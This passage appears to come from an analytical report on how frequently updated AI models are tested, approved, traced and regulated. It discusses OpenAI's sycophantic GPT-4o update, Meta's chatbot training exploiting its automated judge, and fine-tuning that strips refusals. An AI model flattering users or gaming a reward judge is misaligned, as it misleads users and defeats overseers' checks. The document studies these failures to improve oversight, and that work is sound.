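The update's offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague objection against the good results, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

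Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a slightly different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told the newspaper that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the reviewers had identified the problem, and the failure lay entirely in the decision to release the update.

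OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every request, which reduced the flattery without changing the model's weights. On Monday 28 April they started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

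The rollback didn't remove the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. An earlier version would have been less flattering but worse at maths, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. It doesn't attribute these cases to HH, which was in general use for only a few days.

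Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post on OpenAI's account, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. People made that decision, so supporters of automatic updating can fairly say that human review failed despite a warning. Supporters of human review can reply that only human judgement had picked up the fault. HH would also have been released by a script applying the same tests, or under a plan whose limits didn't mention flattery.

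How much weight such a warning should get is less clear. OpenAI investigated this objection because it turned out to be right. Testers may also have felt uneasy about many harmless updates, but nobody publishes post-mortems of those. Without knowing how often testers raise false alarms, a developer can't tell how often harmless updates would be blocked if any one tester could stop a release.

### Whether OpenAI carried out its reforms

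In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, it promised to treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, measure sycophancy before release, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

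OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives scores on a fixed set of conversations that resemble real use, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with gpt-5-main for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a good result on a similar score is weaker evidence than it looks. The live figures help because they come from conversations that nobody prepared for the test.

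OpenAI has also published results for at least one smaller update. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the one launched on 3 October and introduces new tests, including one for emotional reliance.

The promise to block launches is harder to check because a launch that OpenAI blocks may leave no public trace. In the system card, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Researchers read the failures in the latter category and judged them low in severity. OpenAI still had to decide how much decline to accept, and it released the model and said it would work on both categories.

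OpenAI also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but this will be difficult to put into practice. GPT-5 includes a router that decides which model should answer each request, and OpenAI trains it continuously on signals such as users switching models. If every change to the router counts as a launch, OpenAI has a great many launches to review and announce.

### Fifteen versions of a Meta chatbot

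A single bad release doesn't show how often human reviewers approve bad updates. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. It describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Before a full release, a version had to pass automated tests and a red-team review, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Meta also ran week-long A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic on each version.

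Seven of the eight increased both how regularly people used the characters, by up to 8.8%, and how much those users did with them, by up to 19.4%. New features account for some of these gains. In one test, adding image generation raised regular use by 1.7%.

Version 12 was the exception. Regular use barely changed, and the amount of use per person fell by 2.9%. Meta's automated judge, a model trained on people's preferences, had rated the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, compared with 50–65% for successful releases. On conversations from internal testing, it rated the new version higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the judge's weaknesses instead of improving the chatbot.

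Meta now treats a large gap between these two figures as a warning and tries to keep the preference rate below 65%. The limit is unusual because it rejects a candidate for scoring too well, but it is a good example of people learning from a failure and writing a rule that software can apply to later releases. Versions 13 to 15 followed it, and engagement rose again.

The seven updates counted as successes because they increased engagement. OpenAI's HH would have counted too, because people in its A/B test came back more often. Meta also tracked other things, such as preachy answers and unnecessary refusals, but the headline record can't show how many of its updates were good for users.

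Meta also didn't trust thumbs up as a direct reward. Users tended to give them to goodbyes, as they had with hearts in Meta's earlier study, and often gave none when the model asked a useful question. Meta used predicted thumbs up only to help choose training examples.

### What a test can detect

A release test can miss a real fault because it has too few conversations. Suppose an update raises the share of conversations with some fault from p₁ to p₂. The number a developer needs from each version is roughly

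n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a rise of this size four times out of five. Each row of the table shows a fault whose rate doubles.

| Share of conversations with the fault | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|
| From 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| From 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
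| From 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| From 0.01% to 0.02% | about 235,000 |

Rare faults can matter a great deal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI would need data from about 34,000 users of each version to detect a doubling of that rate.

A popular chatbot has enough users for a large A/B test within minutes. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and 0.1% of them would have been 500,000, so OpenAI's A/B test can't have failed because its sample was too small. The test didn't measure flattery, so it couldn't have detected it with any number of users.

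*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes an automatic gate that releases a model only if it passes all four checks. A check that nobody has run counts as failed, which is a sensible safeguard against skipped tests. One check uses only the test items on which the old and new versions differ. If they differ on 20 items, the new version has to win at least 15, since a version that was no better would do that only about 2% of the time. Another check fails the new version if its accuracy on any earlier release's test set falls by more than five points.

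Measuring a fault in thousands of conversations also requires a reliable grader. A person spending two minutes on each conversation would need about 150 hours to read 2,300 from each of two versions, so developers usually have a model do it. If the model finds 80% of the faulty conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, a rise in the true fault rate from 1% to 2% raises the measured rate only from 5.75% to 6.5%. To detect that rise, the developer needs about 16,000 conversations per version, instead of 2,300 with error-free grading.

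Graders of sycophancy can be much worse than that. *FIGS* (2026) repeated an established test in which a model answers 400 questions and then faces increasingly strong objections. GPT-4o, acting as grader, flagged 93 of the replies to the strongest objection as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40, including only 29 that GPT-4o had flagged. A developer that switched from GPT-4o to Gemini between releases could report that sycophancy had more than halved, even if the model hadn't changed. The test also counts a reply as sycophantic when the model corrects a wrong answer after an objection, even though the model should do this.

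Human labels are also noisy, which can hide a real improvement. Nie and colleagues trained an automated judge to predict which of two replies people find more engaging. Training left its accuracy at 59.0% when measured against one annotator's choice per pair, but raised it from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where three annotators agreed.

### Reusing a test

Even an accurate test becomes less reliable as a developer uses it repeatedly. If 30 candidate models would each answer 80% of all possible questions correctly, chance alone will typically move their scores on a 500-question test up or down by about 1.8 points. If the results are independent, the best of the 30 will score around 83.7%. A developer who picks that model and reports its score will claim an improvement of nearly four points that doesn't exist, because the model would score about 80% on 500 new questions.

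A lucky score also does harm later if it becomes the baseline for the next candidate, because a real improvement to 82% would then look like a decline. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes an automated system that completed 1,586 evaluations of recommendation models, identifies this as a risk when a single run can change the baseline. Engineers still choose which of the system's models to launch.

A test also becomes weaker when the developer adjusts the training after each result, even if the developer never trains on the test's questions. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of a program that could copy a trustworthy program's decisions on every stored test case and be wrong everywhere else. It would pass the test however often the developer ran it.

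Their remedy is to test every update on new cases and to make the tests stricter as updates accumulate. They study AI systems that analyse data, for example to decide whether a new feature in a shopping app increases sales. A bad version is one that announces too many effects that don't exist. If the developer accepts a total risk δ of ever releasing a bad version, update number r gets a share of

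δᵣ = (6/π²) × δ / r²

With δ at 0.5%, the first update may use about 0.3%, and the tenth only 0.003%. These figures leave out a small reserve. The shares shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds δ, however many updates there are. By contrast, the medical approval policy in the earlier section limited errors only within a window of 15 updates.

The new method requires surprisingly few extra test cases. The number grows with the logarithm of 1/δᵣ, so update 1,752 would need only about 3.3 times as many as the first. In two simulations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten successive updates. Without any check, the rate of false findings reached 9.8% and 18.3%, against a target of 5%. With the new method, the rate stayed at or below 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96% of the ability to find real effects that they would have had with the best valid updates.

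Sun and colleagues can do this because a computer can generate unlimited data sets with known right answers. A chatbot developer has no such source of realistic conversations about a divorce or a failing business. The developer has to collect new test conversations from users and grade them, which raises the problem of the grader again.

Tests also become outdated because users change. In Meta's records, an automated judge trained on data up to late September 2024 chose the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5% of September's comparisons but only 57.2% of October's, where random guessing would score about 50%. Meta periodically replaced its test prompts and kept them separate from its training data.

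### How the pace of releases changes the numbers

Composer's five-hour cycle allows up to 1,752 releases a year. The table compares that pace with monthly releases, assuming that 2% of updates are harmful and the gate stops 90% of those. The last two rows show how many days a year users have a bad version, ignoring overlaps.

| | Every five hours | Monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Updates in a year | 1,752 | 12 |
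| Harmful updates | 35 | 0.24 |
| Harmful updates released | 3.5 | 0.02 |
| Bad days, if the next release removes the fault | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bad days, if each fault lasts ten days | 35 | 0.24 |

The fast developer releases three or four harmful updates a year, and the slow one releases about one every 40 years. But if the next release removes each fault, both developers' users spend the same amount of time with a bad version, because a bad monthly release stays in service 146 times as long as a bad fast one. The fast cycle is worse when faults outlast the release that introduced them. Faults will often persist like this, as Composer's tendency to ask questions instead of editing apparently did.

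The two developers wouldn't have the same rates, though, because a five-hour update makes a much smaller change than a monthly one. If a monthly update were 146 of the small ones added together, and each had an independent 2% chance of containing a harmful change, about 95% of monthly updates would contain at least one. Even if its gate stopped nine in ten of those updates, the monthly developer would still release a bad version about once a year.

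However, a monthly gate would catch a larger share of faults than a gate on five-hour releases. Suppose that the training data slowly raises a fault from 1% of conversations to 2% over a month. The monthly gate needs about 2,300 conversations from each version to detect the rise. A gate that compares each five-hour release with the one before has to detect a rise of less than 0.01 of a percentage point, which would take about 33 million conversations from each version. A developer that releases often therefore also needs to compare each version with an older, fixed one, because undetected rises can accumulate, just as small acceptable losses can.

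Small updates make a sudden fault easier to trace, because less has changed. They would have been some help to OpenAI, which had to work out afterwards which parts of HH had caused the problem. But they might not have prevented the release, because each part had passed its own test.

### Reviewers who approve machine output in bulk

All of this assumes that a reviewer is as careful with the thousandth update as with the first. Nobody seems to have studied this for model updates, but several groups have studied how reviewing large amounts of AI-written code affects programmers.

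In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes proposed by coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. From each person's earlier reviews to their later ones, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When they grouped the reviews by the reviewer's experience instead, the approval rate was 27.9% in the least experienced tenth and 42.4% in the most experienced, which also had 22% fewer comments per review.

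Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely approved more of the agents' code because they got used to approving it. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the companies also updated their agents during 2025, and the study didn't measure whether the code got better. If it did, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the drop in comments doesn't show which explanation is right, though Yu and colleagues suggest it might.

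Workload is probably one factor in whether reviewers catch bad updates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't reverse changes noticeably more often afterwards, which is mildly reassuring, but the reversal rate excludes bad changes that nobody noticed.

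AI research shows similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and accounts that use automation to submit many changes. In early 2024, people reviewed about half of the changes these accounts submitted. By 2026 the share had fallen below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis followed the same active projects throughout.

Some programmers in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) find reading AI-written code more tiring than writing their own, and one warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". A model update could lower it further, because a reviewer can read a code change line by line, while someone approving new weights sees test results that probably look much like yesterday's.

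If reviewers on the five-hour cycle stopped 60% of harmful updates instead of 90%, the number released each year would rise from 3.5 to 14. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, taking a second look after a long run of approvals, and showing reviewers how their own approval rates have changed. Updating less often and sending reviewers only the updates that software flags as unusual would also help.

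### Comparing human and automatic approval

No published study appears to have compared human and automatic approval of the same language-model updates. The gate in *The Frontier Must Grow* releases models automatically. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a system that automates every step before release, then requires a person's approval. During its tests, a software migration replaced the weights of two models in the middle of a run, without anyone requesting it. Neither kind of gate would catch such a change, so users could get a different version from the one approved.

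The largest comparison of human and automated approval concerns ordinary code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, an automated system that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and put about 332,000 of them into use. Engineers reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and they caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often.

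However, RADAR considers only changes that already look safe. One of its components predicts which changes will cause incidents, and Adams and colleagues say it can catch 60% of those that do by flagging the riskiest 10% of all changes. The flagged changes then cause incidents at six times the average rate and the rest at 0.44 times, a 13-fold difference before any review. RADAR usually applies a much stricter cut-off, so this sorting could account for most of the fiftyfold difference. The researchers don't claim that automatic review caused the difference.

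RADAR is still good evidence for automatic approval within limits. People decide which sources of changes qualify, based partly on each source's record over the previous 60 days. Software caps how many changes some sources can make in a day, and a delay gives people time to reject machine-written changes. When Meta relaxed the risk limit to admit the safest half of changes instead of the safest quarter, it saw no sign of more harm. A similar scheme for models would need a way to predict which updates are risky, but small amounts of harmless-looking data can do a lot of damage.

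*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) comes closer to a direct comparison. It simulates an AI system that screens credit cases and has to adapt when conditions change. The model's weights stay fixed, and each update changes the rules and software around it. In every type of moderate change, an automatic loop with a gate made fewer errors while adapting than a simulated human engineer. In one type of severe change, the loop did worse, with 500 excess errors against 408, because it recovered in only half the runs. But the researchers simply assumed that the engineer's update would arrive 2,000 cases late, and they don't claim that the loop is better than a person.

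In one run, the automatic gate stopped an update that a hurried reviewer might well have approved. The system had been raising too many false alarms about cases with a formal designation, so the loop proposed to stop treating a designation as a reason for an alarm. The change would have removed 287 false alarms and added only four, but it would also have turned 864 correct decisions into mistakes by clearing cases that deserved an alarm. The gate rejected the update because it separately checked cases the old version had got right.

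A proper experiment would give the same candidate updates to reviewers and to a script, and count the bad ones that each let through. To tell a check that catches 90% of bad updates from one that catches 80%, researchers would need about 200 bad updates for each. If 2% of updates are bad, that means roughly 10,000 updates, which would take more than five years at one release every five hours. They could get an answer much sooner by planting known faults in some of the candidates, as long as the reviewers didn't know which ones.

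## Who answers for a model that keeps changing

Any gate will let some bad updates through. Anyone harmed by one will want to know what went wrong and who will fix it. If a model stays the same for months, the developer can at least rerun the version that gave the harmful answer. On Composer's schedule, hundreds of newer versions may have replaced it before anyone notices the harm.

### Tracing one harmful answer

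Suppose a coding assistant that updates every five hours writes a login page for a small clinic and leaves out a security check. Ninety days and 432 releases later, a thief uses the gap to copy patient data. The clinic asks the developer why the assistant wrote that code. The developer needs several records to answer.

| Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint that answered, with its system prompt, saved notes and fetched documents | What produced the code (the time of the request isn't enough if an A/B test was running) |
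| The interactions that trained this checkpoint and earlier ones, and the accounts they came from | Whether users taught the model the fault, by accident or on purpose |
| The version of the reward | Whether leaving out the check raised the score |
| The test results, and a list of tests that nobody ran | Whether anyone could have seen the fault before release |
| The release decision | Which person approved it, or which script, and who set the script's limits |

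If the developer has kept its checkpoints, engineers can search for the release that introduced the fault. They give the clinic's request to a version halfway through the history. If its answer includes the security check, the fault came later, and if not, the fault was already there. Each step halves the number of candidates, so 11 steps are enough for a year's 1,752 releases. Each step takes several tries because the model's answers vary. If faulty versions leave out the check in 5% of answers and sound ones never do, engineers need 59 answers from a faulty version for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

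This search works only if the fault appeared in one release. If the fault developed gradually over several updates, no single update is to blame, and the developer has to explain why nobody noticed the trend.

Keeping the checkpoints is affordable. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so releasing one every five hours for a year would require about 350 terabytes of storage. The users' interactions are harder to keep because they contain private code and conversations.

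### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real investigation of a much less serious fault. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in their checks. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

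Mentions of goblins multiplied with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. Replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in all other replies.

OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures. OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion in outputs without that personality. OpenAI thinks the model's own writing helped to spread the habit, because some rewarded replies mentioned goblins and OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for later training.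 This would have made the model more likely to use the word. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI could do this because it still had the live traffic, the outputs from training, their scores under each reward and the later training examples. The fault was also one that a word search could count, unlike a missing security check. Even so, OpenAI didn't retire the personality until March, about four months after the first count in November, and Composer could go through more than 500 releases in that time.

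OpenAI says it gave these rewards "unknowingly", and it doesn't name anyone who approved them.

### Why names and records are both needed

The developer of the clinic's assistant may be able to name the engineer who approved the release, but without other records the clinic could blame her and still not know what went wrong. If the developer didn't keep the test results she saw, nobody can tell whether she ignored a warning or saw only good scores. The developer also needs the earlier checkpoints to test whether the fault was already there weeks before she approved the release.

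Even complete records don't settle who is responsible. They might show that a script released the version because it met every limit, that a committee had set those limits a year earlier, that an engineer who has since left wrote the reward, and that 300 users accepted code without the check. All of them contributed to the fault, and most could fairly say they had done their jobs. The records explain the cause, but the developer's own rules, its contracts and the law determine whether anyone has to repair the damage or compensate the clinic.

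Supporters of human review want a person to approve each release, partly because someone who may have to explain a decision has a reason to make it carefully. Supporters of automatic updating can reply that a script leaves better records, because its limits and the scores it compared with them are on file, while a person may never write down her reasons for approving a release. If a plan sets the limits in advance, whoever approved the plan is the natural person to answer for updates that comply with it.

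In all three arrangements, it makes most sense to hold someone responsible who could have prevented the harm. An engineer asked to approve one of the day's five releases can refuse it. But if she can't change the reward or stop the loop, the next version will probably have the same fault, and a colleague will be asked to approve it. The developer therefore needs to decide beforehand who has the authority to change the reward or stop the loop, and to name that person along with the approver.

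### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not fix the clinic's login page or any other page where the assistant left out the check. To get those pages repaired, the developer has to work out which customers received code from the faulty versions and warn them.

The fault can also return through the training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI tried to suppress the goblins with a prompt instruction, which did not change the model's weights. It also published a command for users who wanted the goblins back.

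How much a faulty version affects later training depends on the update loop. If the version was in service for three of the last 30 days before a rollback, a developer who trains on those 30 days of interactions will take about a tenth of the data from it, unless someone excludes that data. A loop like Cursor's, which relies on data from the current version, would discard the faulty version's data but would have to wait for new data from the restored version. In either case, notes that the faulty version saved outside the weights remain until someone deletes them.

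### Removing one lesson from the weights

Instead of going back to an old version, a developer might try to remove only the bad lesson. Researchers call this machine unlearning, though Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, complain that the term has become too loose. They would reserve it for cases where the developer specifies exactly which training records to forget, and the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without them. If A(D) is the model that training produces from data D, and F is the set of records to forget, an unlearning method U should satisfy

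U(A(D), F) ≈ A(D \ F)

where D \ F is the data without those records.

According to Yoon and colleagues, many evaluations test only whether the model still discloses the material, so a model can pass by refusing to answer. It may still have abilities it learned from the material. In the clinic's case, the assistant might stop writing that login page but still leave out security checks elsewhere.

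Most methods fine-tune the model on the data it is supposed to forget, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) explains. One of them, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse:

θ′ = θ + η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, and L is the model's loss on the records to forget. Ordinary training subtracts the last term to make those records more likely, and gradient ascent adds it to make them less likely. The formula doesn't identify what else the model learned from the records.

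The results of unlearning are fragile. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites studies suggesting that many methods mainly suppress the material instead of removing it. A small amount of further training can bring it back, and in one study even training on harmless, unrelated data did so. This is a particular problem for a model that keeps learning, because its next round of training may be only hours away. It is unclear how quickly a removed lesson would return in a live update loop, so a developer who relies on unlearning should test for it before every later release.

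Retraining without the bad records is more dependable, but it is still inexact when the model has been learning from reactions to its own outputs. Suppose version 10 learned from a poisoned batch, and versions 11 to 50 learned from users' reactions to what version 10 and its successors wrote. Deleting the batch leaves those reactions in the data, so the retrained model isn't the one the developer would have had if users had been reacting to an unpoisoned model. To get that model, the developer would have to go back to version 9 and collect all the later data again.

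### The people whose data trains the model

A user who regrets sharing her data has the same problem, because a company can stop using her conversations but can't reliably remove their effect from the weights. The table compares the terms in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, and Anthropic's and GitHub's pages on training and storage.

| Service | Training on individual accounts | Training on business accounts | Stated retention of training data |
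|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out | Off by default | None given |
| Claude | The user has to choose | Separate terms | Up to five years, de-identified |
| GitHub Copilot | On unless the user opts out | Not used | None given |
| Cursor | Only with Privacy Mode off | Off by default for teams | None given |

OpenAI's training opt-out has gaps. It covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Whatever the user's setting, it may also train on sessions from personal accounts in Daybreak, a program for sensitive cybersecurity work. Codex has a separate control for context from the user's coding environment.

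Anthropic's opt-out reaches further back. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company promises to leave both stored and new chats out of future training. Opting out doesn't affect training that has already started, and Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by safety software to train its safety models. When it introduced the choice in 2025, Anthropic told existing users that they had until 8 October to decide, and that after that they would have to choose before they could keep using Claude. It keeps data attached to ratings and bug reports for five years.

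GitHub gave users 30 days' notice in its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) and honoured earlier opt-outs. It can train on code from a private repository if a user has Copilot working on it, but it doesn't train on code that is only stored there. It may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model developers.

Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that business customers can enforce Privacy Mode for all their staff. Individuals make their own choice when they create an account. In *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, written for a company that sells privacy services, Martisiute admits to accidentally allowing training.

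When training is on by default, a user who never opens the settings shares her data without having decided to. Some of that data may be code that belongs to a client who had no say. Excluding business accounts also skews what the model learns. GitHub will train on data from individual customers and from staff at Microsoft and GitHub, so the habits of other large companies will be underrepresented.

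Fast updating gives people less time to withdraw their conversations before a model trains on them. A user has 15 days on average if training is monthly, but two and a half hours if it runs every five hours. This is a reason to update slowly even if reviewers never catch a fault, although a fast loop could offer the same protection by holding new data for a few weeks before training on it.

Privacy also conflicts with tracing. The clinic's investigators want interactions from more than 90 days ago, while a user who deletes a chat expects it to be gone. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models on every platform for 30 days for safety work, but the clinic would need them for longer. Developers may keep de-identified training data long enough, but it may not show which account supplied a bad example. A developer could replace account names with random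 codes and store the key separately. Investigators could then see that one account had supplied 200 suspicious ratings without learning whose account it was.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. The hospital program whose false predictions of death came true would be a clear case of such a loop. Article 15 also requires providers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so a provider that frequently updates its system has to keep that figure correct.

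Three other articles are relevant to responsibility. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs could help identify the version that gave an answer, but they wouldn't necessarily show which data or reward produced it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use, and override or stop it, which is different from having a person approve each update. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release.

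An amending regulation postponed most of these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists automatic logging and human oversight among the postponed duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 72 is in another chapter, so its date may not have changed, but it has little to apply to until the rules that define high-risk systems take effect.

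General-purpose models come under different rules, which already apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model updated every five hours for a year, or 1,752 times, would therefore still be one model in law. The provider can't escape its duties by claiming that the version that did the harm no longer exists, and it has to keep the model's documentation up to date. But an update doesn't create a new model that needs its own assessment.

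Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must assess risks continuously. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. If a model is updated every five hours, most releases would presumably get only the ongoing measures.

Responsibility can shift when another company modifies the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If that took 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a company that used more than 10²⁴ to modify the model would become a provider itself, though it would have to document only its own changes. Computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues showed with Llama-3.1-8B that training on 100 harmless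 examples, which takes a tiny fraction of that threshold, can be enough to undo most of a model's refusals. The FAQ also doesn't state whether a company that keeps retraining somebody else's model has to add up the computing power used for each update.

The guidelines aren't binding and don't cover liability, so they don't determine whether the clinic gets compensation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that before then, the Commission's AI Office relied mainly on talking to companies about compliance.

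### Whether users find out

These rules give ordinary users little information about updates. Providers send technical documentation to the AI Office when it asks, and give separate documentation to businesses that build on the model. The public gets a summary of the training content. A company that builds hospital software on the model should therefore receive updated documentation, but the provider doesn't have to tell someone using the chatbot at home that it now behaves differently.

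California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, comes closer to requiring notice. It requires developers of the most heavily trained models to publish a report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A routine update made every five hours probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

Otherwise, users depend on what developers choose to publish. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even small updates, and it has published results for at least one. It publicly explained the goblins on 29 April 2026, about five months after it first counted them.

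Few people would read a notice every five hours. It would be more useful for the developer to attach a version number to each answer and publish a list of withdrawn versions. The clinic could then have looked up the release that wrote its login page and fixed the gap before the theft, if the developer had found the fault by then.
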